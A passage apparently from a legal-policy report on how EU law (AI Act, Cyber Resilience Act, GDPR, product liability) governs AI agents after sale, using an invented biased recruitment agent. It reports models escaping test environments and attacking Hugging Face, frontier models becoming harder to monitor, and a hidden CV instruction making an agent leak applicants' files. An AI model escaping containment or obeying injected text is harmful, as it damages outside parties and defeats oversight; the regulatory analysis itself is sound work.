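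Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for validated devices. After adjusting for factors such as company type and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that a lack of validation was still associated with 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since the devices may have differed in other ways. The sample of 60 devices is also small, and a few of them had many recalls.

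*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Problems with how people used the device were among those most strongly associated with recall, though the estimate is very uncertain. Manufacturers recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of standalone software. The standalone software may have been safer, but its makers may also have fixed faults through ordinary updates. Lee and colleagues say their own count excludes updates that companies didn't label as recalls.

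Chen and colleagues found that software accounted for 46% of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 9% of recalls across all devices cleared by the same route. They attributed 68 of the 162 to the original software design and only seven to later software changes or poor control of them. This is only tentative evidence that changes after sale matter less than the initial design, because the manufacturers were still investigating another 37 recalls, and a device that reads scans changes much less after sale than an office agent that gets new instructions every day.

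All three studies support checking AI products early and often after sale. They provide less evidence on how quickly authorities could correct an agent. A company can deliver an update much faster than it can replace hardware, but many of the device recalls remained open for years. The studies don't establish whether the delay was in making the repair, installing it or confirming that it worked.

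### An order against the office agent

In September 2028, an authority receives 11 complaints from women whom seven retailers have rejected. It asks the retailers which software they use, and all seven name the office agent.

An inspector opens an account under a cover identity and submits 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The agent shortlists men and women almost equally often. The authority then has the vendor produce copies of 60 customers' agents, including the agents' notes, and repeats the test on each. Nine of the copies shortlist men about eight percentage points more often than women, exceeding the vendor's own limit of two. When the authority removes the notes, the gap disappears.

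The vendor's documentation shows that it tested the agent only with an empty memory. The authority concludes that the vendor failed to manage a foreseeable risk under Article 9. The vendor has ten working days to comment and argues that managers approve every rejection. This argument is weak because each manager sees only individual cases and can't recognise the pattern.

The authority gives the vendor 15 working days to:

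- stop the agent using notes on past invitations to rank applicants anywhere in the EU;
- preserve the existing notes and logs for the investigation;
- repeat the tests on 60 agents the authority selects, including some applications the vendor hasn't seen;
- warn its customers that earlier rankings may have been unfair.

The authority also allows further supply for recruitment only if the vendor repeats the tests whenever it replaces the model. The retailers can continue to use the agent for everything else. If the vendor misses the deadline, the authority can prohibit the agent's supply for recruitment on the national market and notify the other member states.

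The order protects future applicants but doesn't reopen the 11 women's applications. The retailers may choose to review them after the warning, but Article 79 doesn't require this.

The authority would have a weaker case against the vendor if the vendor had consistently excluded hiring from the agent's intended purpose. The seven retailers would probably have become providers by using the agent to rank applicants, so the authority could order them to stop. But the vendor would have breached no high-risk requirement, and Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020 wouldn't help because the applicants aren't users. The authority would have to act against each retailer separately, while the vendor could keep selling the same agent with the same default settings.

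## Which authority acts, and with what resources

In the invented case of September 2028, a national authority orders the office agent's vendor to stop using old notes to rank applicants. The authority can do this only because the vendor rents its model from another company. If the vendor had developed the model itself, the authority would have had to ask the AI Office in Brussels to act, and might have waited four months for an answer.

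The AI Act divides enforcement between the member states and the European Commission. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems built on them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model. Enforcement is still mainly national, and Marcelin notes that researchers see a risk that it will be uneven.

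### When the AI Office supervises a system

Under Article 75(1), which Regulation 2026/1744 rewrote in July, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company, or two companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Office is also the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act.

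The European Commission's *Article 75* lists four kinds of system that stay with national authorities even if the provider built its own model:

- systems related to products under the legislation in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

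According to the recitals, these exceptions exist mainly because some sectors already have specialised supervisors. Recruitment is not one of the exceptions, so if a model company sells its own hiring agent, the AI Office supervises the agent.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. All other deployers remain under national supervision, so a single complaint about an agent may involve two authorities.

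### Two identical agents under different authorities

Suppose the company that supplies the office agent's model also sells its own office agent. Both agents have the same software, model and sales material, and both rank women lower than equally qualified men. Which authority supervises each agent still depends on whether the company selling it also made the model.

| Agent | Provider's supervisor | Customer's supervisor |
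|---|---|---|
| The vendor's agent, on a rented model | National authority | National authority |
| The model supplier's own agent | AI Office | National authority |
| The vendor's agent, after the model supplier has bought the vendor | AI Office | National authority |
| The model supplier's agent, sold for running a power grid | National authority | National authority |
| The model supplier's agent, in the supplier's own personnel department | AI Office | AI Office |

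The rule makes sense because the AI Office already examines the model, so it is well placed to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the software around it. The rule also gives a company with customers in 27 countries a single supervisor. Marcelin compares the AI Act with EU data protection law, under which national authorities must cooperate in cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop". The AI Act has no equivalent for the vendor, which may hear from several national authorities about the same agent.

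The drawback is that supervision depends on corporate ownership rather than on the harm. If the model supplier buys the vendor, supervision moves to Brussels even though the agent hasn't changed. Article 75 has no rule for investigations already under way then. The two supervisors could also judge the same fault differently, for instance if one accepts a gap of three percentage points between men and women and the other does not.

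Article 75(2) reduces this risk. It covers general-purpose AI systems, such as the vendor's agent, that customers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. A national authority that has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it. The national authority must also inform the other authorities, but it still makes the decision.

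The rule is harder to apply to an agent that uses several models. A vendor might sort emails with a small model of its own and rent a larger one for difficult decisions. Article 75 doesn't specify whether the vendor's own model is enough to bring the whole agent under the AI Office. Jurisdiction could sensibly depend on which model caused the suspected fault, but an authority may not know that until it has investigated.

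A similar problem arises if a retailer buys the model supplier's agent and uses it for hiring against the supplier's instructions, which makes the retailer the agent's provider under Article 25. A national authority is probably responsible for the retailer, because Article 75 requires the same provider to have developed both the model and the system, and the retailer developed neither.

### Requests and incident reports

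A national authority that suspects the model supplier's agent can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules the company may have broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it may decline to act if it gives reasons. A rejected applicant can also complain to the AI Office directly.

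In the meantime, the national authority can act against the retailers, for example if they haven't assigned anyone competent to oversee the agent. But it can't order the supplier to correct the agent, even if every retailer has the same problem.

Reports of serious incidents also take a different route. The vendor of the agent with the rented model reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The model supplier reports to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to the country where the supplier or its legal representative is based. If the agent harms applicants in Spain and the supplier's representative is in Ireland, Article 75 requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Spanish one. The AI Office can and should inform both.

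### The AI Office's powers over models

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions agents among the tools that use such models. It also lists loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

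Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may first discuss the problem with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

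Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information, wherever it is headquartered.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, evaluators may get as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for the provider to adjust its model to the tests. A cover identity has a similar effect when an inspector buys an agent.

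Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. But in urgent cases, where the provider appears to have broken the rules and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

If a model were recalled, every agent built on it would stop working or need another model at once, and the office agent's vendor would probably have to reassess its agent after switching. The AI Office is therefore likely to prefer a narrower remedy, such as better safeguards, except for the most serious risks.

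### Different powers over models and systems

The AI Office has separate powers over the systems that it alone supervises, under Articles 75a to 75c, which Regulation 2026/1744 added to the Act. In some respects these powers go further than those it has over models.

| Power | Models | Systems under the AI Office alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Requests, with fines for refusal | Voluntary requests or binding decisions |
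| Examination | Access to the model, including source code and weights | Remote and on-site inspections, orders for access |
| Fines | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches |
| Daily penalties | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

During an on-site inspection, officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93, which set out the AI Office's powers over models, don't provide for such visits. The Office could therefore enter a model company's offices over a suspected breach involving its agent, but not over one involving the model alone. It may use what it collects to enforce any part of the AI Act, so evidence from an inspection about the agent could still help in a case about the model.

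Under Article 89, companies that build on another company's model can complain to the AI Office about their supplier. If a new model makes the office agent reject more applicants, the vendor might file such a complaint, but it would need to show that the supplier broke its duties as a model provider, for instance by withholding required documentation. A supplier doesn't breach those duties merely by releasing a model that ranks applicants worse than the old one.

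### Whether the powers reach models in testing

The AI Office sent its first questions to individual companies because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems while the two companies were testing the models. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the resulting dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test environment as having been put into service.

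An unnamed Commission official said the AI Office won't enforce the rules during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models attacked, has customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI didn't supply a model to Hugging Face by attacking it. Similarly, if a prototype car rolls off a test track and hits a shop, the manufacturer hasn't placed the car on the market, though the shop can still sue for the damage.

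Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Although an escaped model operates in the real world, an accidental escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument is more convincing for a model already on the market, because its provider must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks. OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and tests of a released model do not count as pre-release testing.

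The Commission has a much weaker case over a research model that the company never releases. If the company later put the same model on the market, the Commission could use an escape as evidence of poor risk management. Until then, the wording of Article 2(8) supports Scannell's position, and legislators would probably have to amend the Act to give the AI Office clear powers.

This gap matters less for kettles. A faulty prototype rarely harms anyone outside the laboratory, so product law could safely start with the first sale. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders before it is sold, and the company may not intend to sell it at all.

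### Enforcement steps in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

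The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

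OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies requests, which became public in October. The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

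| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Powers over models take effect |
| 24 August | First requests for information to model providers |
| October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents become public |
| November | Commission asks both companies for more details |
| Early December | Commission is still assessing the replies |

None of this has led to a fine or a formal corrective measure. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. National authorities do not appear to have ordered anyone to correct an agent under the AI Act either, which is unsurprising because the high-risk rules don't apply until 2 December 2027.

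Some observers find the Commission too hesitant. The Digital SME Alliance, a business group, complained in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with silence. A Commission official told the same outlet that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Three civil society groups and their supporters, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, want the Commission to follow up its requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

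Four months is a short time for a case against a large company, and a rushed decision could easily fail in court. But the Commission can evaluate a model without first opening formal proceedings, so if it doubts the companies' answers, it could start testing now.

### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. That is a small team for examining the most advanced models of several large companies, especially since the AI Office must also supervise those companies' own agents. The office's workload will grow in December 2027, when the rules for recruitment and other listed uses begin to apply.

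In a recital of Regulation 2026/1744, the legislators call on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate money, equipment and people, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. However, they leave the decision to the normal EU budget procedure and set no figure.

The AI Office can also hire outside experts and auditors, borrow investigators from national authorities and ask those authorities to carry out inspections for it. It can recover the costs of its work on a system from a company that has broken the rules. It still needs permanent staff to decide what to test and whether to believe the results.

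The open letter also calls for the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties for model providers depend on the companies' own declarations. Bot Mutiny reports that the Scientific Panel has told Virkkunen that leading companies' cybersecurity and safety practices are inadequate and that many incidents may go unreported. If the panel is right, an office that relies mostly on companies' answers will miss many problems.

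### Countries without an authority

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of single points of contact had entries for eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act, published a more detailed count on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves independent testing organisations. Twelve had made some progress, such as a draft law or one designation. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither. The Institute's table shows that Spain and the nine countries with both authorities had also designated a point of contact.

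The number has probably risen since. Poland's lower house had passed its law only six days before the count, and a German bill was waiting for parliament. But even a country that designated its authority this autumn has little time to hire and train people before December 2027.

National arrangements also differ. Cyprus has given all the main roles to its communications commissioner, whereas Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. A draft Dutch law would use ten. A specialised body may know a lot about recruitment but have nobody who can test an agent, while a telecommunications regulator may have people who can test one but know little about recruitment. Small countries in particular may find it hard to hire people with both kinds of expertise.

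A country with no market surveillance authority can't ask the AI Office to examine an agent built by a model company under Article 75 of the AI Act. Its equality body may also struggle to get the agent's documentation. All 27 countries have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but since July the Act has required these bodies to request such documents through the market surveillance authority. They can still use any powers they have under other laws.

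### The record for ordinary goods

Market surveillance of physical goods shows what a more established system can achieve. Authorities in the EU and neighbouring countries share warnings about dangerous non-food products through the Safety Gate network. They issued 4,137 alerts in 2024, the most since the network began in 2003, according to the European Commission's annual figures. They also reported 4,279 follow-up actions, for example when they found a product that another country had warned about.

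These figures count the dangerous products that authorities found, not the checks they carried out, so they don't show what share of goods breaks the rules. A rise in alerts may mean that products have become more dangerous or that inspectors have become better at finding dangerous ones.

Cosmetics accounted for about 36% of the alerts, and nearly all of those cosmetics contained a banned synthetic fragrance, which inspectors can often find by reading the list of ingredients. Similarly, authorities will probably find it easiest to catch AI systems with visible faults, such as a missing CE marking or a chatbot that doesn't make clear it is an AI. The office agent's preference for men will probably be harder to catch because it isn't on any label.

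Follow-up also works well for cosmetics because a product has the same contents in Lisbon and Helsinki, so a Finnish inspector who reads a Portuguese alert knows what to look for. With the office agent, the inspector may find a copy that has the same name and version but different notes, and that treats applicants fairly. A useful alert about an agent would have to include the test that revealed the fault, so that other authorities could repeat it on their own retailers' copies.

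The vendor of a hosted agent can correct every copy at once, so a small authority could have a large effect if it can detect a fault.

### The authority for the office agent

The vendor rents its model from a supplier in a different corporate group, so national authorities supervise the vendor. They also supervise the retailers, because these are ordinary deployers. The 11 rejected women can complain to the authority in the country where they applied. That authority can investigate the vendor even if the vendor is based elsewhere in the EU, but it must cooperate with the AI Office because the agent is a general-purpose system.

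The AI Office supervises the company that supplies the model. In the invented case this hardly matters, because the unfair rankings are caused by the agent's notes, which the vendor can stop using. It would matter if the model itself were biased towards men. Even then, the national authority could order the vendor to correct its agent, since the vendor is responsible for the whole system.

But the national authority couldn't order the supplier to change the model. The AI Office could do so only if the supplier had broken its own duties, and a modest bias in ranking job applicants might not amount to a systemic risk. Other vendors' agents could then keep using the same model, and national authorities would have to test and correct them one at a time.

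## Other EU laws that apply after sale

If the office agent ranks job applicants unfairly this winter, EU data protection law already protects them, because it applies to almost any company that handles job applications. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't protect them yet. EU laws on cybersecurity, consumer products, compensation for injuries, machinery and medical devices can also apply to an agent after sale. Whether they do often depends on how the vendor supplies the agent, who uses it and what kind of harm it does.

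### Installed and hosted agents

The Cyber Resilience Act, or *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers an agent that customers download and install, whether or not the agent is high-risk under the AI Act.

The Cyber Resilience Act usually does not cover an agent that customers only open in a web browser. For the Act to apply, users must receive the software and be able to operate it on their side, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's July guidance. For hosted software, the Act's recitals refer instead to the NIS2 Directive, which requires medium-sized and large cloud companies, among others, to manage their cybersecurity risks.

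Many agents combine installed software with a cloud service. If the office agent's vendor offers a desktop program that can't work without the vendor's servers, the Cyber Resilience Act also covers the vendor's software on those servers. It doesn't cover cloud services that another company designs outside the vendor's responsibility, which probably include the rented model. The vendor could therefore bring its agent under the Act by adding a desktop program, without changing how the agent treats applicants.

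### Security updates and 24-hour reports

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities in their products for at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. They must also test their products regularly. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests isn't enough, because manufacturers have to consider whether new threats require new tests. This testing rule applies only to security, though it would be a good rule for an agent's general behaviour too.

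The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

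An attacker could hide text in a CV that makes an installed office agent send other applicants' files to an outside address. If the vendor discovers that attackers are using this trick, it must report it within 24 hours, even if it sells the agent only for booking meeting rooms. But this law does not require the vendor to report that the agent has wrongly rejected thousands of people if no attacker was involved.

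National market surveillance authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act with their usual powers under Regulation 2019/1020. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects them to consult the Commission's non-binding guidance. In exceptional cases, if national authorities haven't dealt with a serious risk, the Commission can itself order a withdrawal or recall across the EU.

Technical standards will be of little help with agents at first. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standards bodies planned 26 standards for particular kinds of product, such as browsers and password managers, but none for agents. The group working on browsers agreed to exclude browsers with agent functions. Most of the general technical standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin.

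Some vendors may also avoid the main duties for a while. Later downloads of an unchanged version don't count as a new placing on the market, and the European Commission's March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats minor updates the same way. A vendor that first offers its agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it under the old rules until it makes a substantial modification.

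### Why a secure agent can still do harm

Security requirements protect a product against people who misuse it or gain access without permission. The office agent ranks women lower because of its notes, not because someone has broken in. It has permission to read the files and send the emails involved, so fixing every vulnerability would not change the ranking.

The calendar agent that deletes reminders to take heart medication is a slightly harder case. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised, and no user wants to lose those reminders. But the user gave the agent permission to edit the calendar and asked it to tidy up, so the agent used its permission badly rather than exceeding it. The requirement would help more if the agent had deleted entries in a calendar it was only allowed to read.

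Article 57 of the Cyber Resilience Act, *Compliant products with digital elements which present a significant cybersecurity risk* (2024), gives authorities power over products that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. As the title suggests, the product must present a significant cybersecurity risk, and a risk to health or fundamental rights isn't enough on its own. One of the recitals describes these risks as alternatives, but it can't override the article. An authority therefore can't use Article 57 against a secure agent that makes harmful decisions.

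### Whether general product safety law covers software

The General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires companies to sell consumers only safe products. It has applied since 13 December 2024 and covers risks that more specific EU laws don't. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that isn't part of a physical product.

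The European Commission says the General Product Safety Regulation covers software. Its Q&A, *EU General Product Safety Regulation*, notes that the law defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use. Its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) mention apps, chatbots and low-risk AI products. Neither document is binding.

According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, the general view before the Commission's answer in November 2024 was that the regulation covered physical products and the software inside them. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, calls the Commission's position questionable given the legislative process. Nannini and colleagues reject it because legislators expressly included software in the new Product Liability Directive at about the same time,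 but not in the regulation.

The legislators were almost certainly aware of the question. Bird & Bird's *General Product Safety Regulation* reported that France proposed regulating standalone software when it took over the Council presidency in 2022. The Disruptive Competition Project's *No, standalone software isn’t a “product”* argued against the proposal and questioned whether software should follow the same safety obligations as a fountain pen. The labelling rules also suit physical products better than software. Companies must put their contact details on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document, and the Commission doesn't accept a QR code alone.

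The Commission still has the better argument. "Any item" is very broad, and the definition includes items that companies supply as part of a service. It would also be odd if consumers had less protection from a dangerous app than from a dangerous appliance. But the legislative history gives software companies a respectable defence, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

If the Commission is right, the company behind the calendar agent must analyse the agent's risks before sale, including risks to mental health. Taylor Wessing reads the guidelines as requiring continuous assessment of products with machine learning, even low-risk ones. The company must also investigate complaints and report any accident that kills someone or seriously affects their health. If it has reason to believe the agent is dangerous, it must fix the problem immediately and inform consumers and the authorities.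 A market surveillance authority would then have a firmer basis for acting against this agent than it has under the AI Act.

The law protects only consumers' health and safety, so it doesn't cover lost money or unfair rankings. It also excludes products meant only for professional use that consumers are unlikely to use themselves, so it doesn't cover the office agent if the vendor sells only to companies. If families can subscribe too, the vendor may have to treat the agent as a consumer product.

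### Compensation for injuries

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that enter the market after that date. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, so the old national rules apply in the meantime.

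The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It therefore covers hosted agents that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Courts enforce the directive when injured people sue, so no authority has to discover the problem first.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which could be very hard with an agent. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose that evidence or has broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively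 difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The claimant may also be able to sue the company that made a defective component, such as the agent's model. National market surveillance authorities, by contrast, have no power over the model supplier.

### Defects that arise after sale

Manufacturers have long been able to defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. This defence could have excused almost any defect in an agent, since so much of an agent's behaviour takes shape later.

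The new directive removes this defence where the defect results from something within the manufacturer's control. This includes software updates, a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, and substantial modifications. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates or allows someone else to. The vendor of a hosted agent therefore can't escape liability by showing that the agent was safe before the vendor installed a new model.

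A product's ability to keep learning is also a factor in deciding whether it is defective. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This should cover an agent that becomes dangerous because of notes stored in its memory, since the vendor designed the memory and can usually limit or delete it.

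The defence may still work for an agent that runs entirely on the customer's machine and that the vendor can no longer update. If a customer substantially modifies an agent outside the vendor's control and then supplies it or puts it into service, the customer may be liable as its manufacturer. Vendors may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the vendor controlled the product, though member states can restrict this defence.

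Agents that escape during testing raise another problem. Gianmarco Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether an AI company need only say it didn't want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent the escape. The second approach makes more sense, because otherwise a company with weak containment could benefit from its own failure.

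### What compensation can deter

Compensation can make rare harms expensive for a company even when an inspector would probably never see them. Suppose that once in every 100,000 tasks, the calendar agent deletes a medical reminder and someone becomes seriously ill as a result. An authority that runs 3,000 tests has about a 3% chance of seeing this happen, but if customers run 20 million tasks a year, about 200 people will fall ill. If all of them sued successfully and received €50,000 each, the company would owe about €10 million a year.

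The company then has its own reason to look for the fault, even if the agent isn't high-risk and nobody is about to inspect it. It also has to care about individual customers' agents that have drifted, since it may have to pay for each injury wherever it happens.

Many victims won't sue, because they don't know what caused the harm or because the claim is too small. Insurance can also weaken companies' incentive to monitor their systems, or strengthen it if insurers charge safer companies less. But Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are excluding many AI risks. A small vendor without insurance may go bankrupt before it has paid all the victims.

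The bigger limitation is that the directive covers only some kinds of damage. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and for the destruction of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination by themselves.

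The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, which Nannini and colleagues seem to overlook. They conclude that the manufacturer of a financial agent is strictly liable for a client's loss when the agent uses outdated data and advises the client to sell. The client may instead have a claim under contract law or other national rules.

The directive also does little for rejected job applicants. An applicant who develops a depressive illness could in theory claim compensation, but would have to show that a defect in the agent caused the illness. National equality law may allow a discrimination claim against the retailer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI where someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

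### Machinery and medical devices

The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 deals more directly with software that changes. It applies from 20 January 2027 and has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". When manufacturers assess risks before sale, they must consider how that behaviour is meant to develop.

The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must enable the machine to record data on safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. Records of new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years. If machine learning performs a safety function in a self-evolving system, an independent body must take part in the conformity assessment.

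A warehouse robot may therefore learn better routes, but not routes outside its permitted area. An office agent's list of tools and permissions could serve the same purpose as the robot's permitted area. The longer record-keeping period would also help, since the AI Act requires companies to keep an agent's logs for only six months.

The Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 covers standalone software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. Such software must work repeatably and reliably, which is hard to reconcile with a model that keeps retraining itself on patients' data. Manufacturers must also monitor their devices after sale. Medical devices are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act because their own rules already cover cybersecurity.

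The most useful idea for agents is trend reporting. A manufacturer must tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The AI Act has no such rule. With one, the office agent's vendor might have to report that harmful actions had doubled from 1% to 2% of tasks, even if none of them was a serious incident.

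National authorities enforce both laws, but neither applies to the office agent.

### Data protection and the power to stop an agent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company's agent processes personal data, whatever the agent's risk category. Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here the controller is the retailer, because it is recruiting for its own shops. The vendor usually processes the data on the retailer's behalf.

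Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents on 18 February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues' summary, the organisation that uses an agent and determines its purposes remains legally responsible even when the agent acts autonomously. So a retailer can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose to rank the applicants. The Dutch authority took a similar position the same month.

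The GDPR's rules on who is responsible are much simpler than the AI Act's rules on who becomes a provider. A retailer that uses an agent is responsible whether its manager asked for a ranking or only told the agent to clear the backlog. Families are the main exception, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities.

The Spanish guidance also says organisations should keep an agent's memory separate for different users and activities, limit how long it stores information and be able to erase personal data. If the retailer followed this advice, notes about last spring's applicants would be much less likely to influence this year's rankings. Nannini and colleagues point out that a memory with limits and records would help with both data protection and behavioural drift.

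Old notes may also be evidence, so the retailer could remove them from the agent but keep a locked copy for as long as the law requires or permits.

The guidance also advises that an agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect people. Any two may be acceptable. The office agent does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, opens the personnel database and sends rejections. The retailer should therefore either have a person check the rejections or remove one of the agent's three abilities.

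Data protection authorities can order companies to change how they process data, erase data or stop processing it, and they can impose fines. An order to stop processing can have the same effect as a recall. In March 2023, Italy's authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and age checks.

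Today, an authority could similarly stop the retailer from using the office agent to rank applicants. However, the GDPR doesn't apply where no personal data are involved, for example if a coding agent deletes a company's software. It also places few duties on a vendor that supplies software but doesn't process the data itself.

### Whether an advance safety regime is missing

Nannini and colleagues claim that agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product fall into a gap "no ex-ante regime currently fills", meaning that no law imposes the necessary safety requirements on them before sale. They argue that the Cyber Resilience Act can require such an agent to be secure, but that no law requires it not to hurt people in normal operation or foreseeable misuse.

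The claim is too broad for AI agents sold to consumers. If the European Commission is right that general product safety law covers software, that law already requires companies to assess risks to consumers' health and safety before sale. Nannini and colleagues avoid this conclusion only by rejecting the Commission's interpretation.

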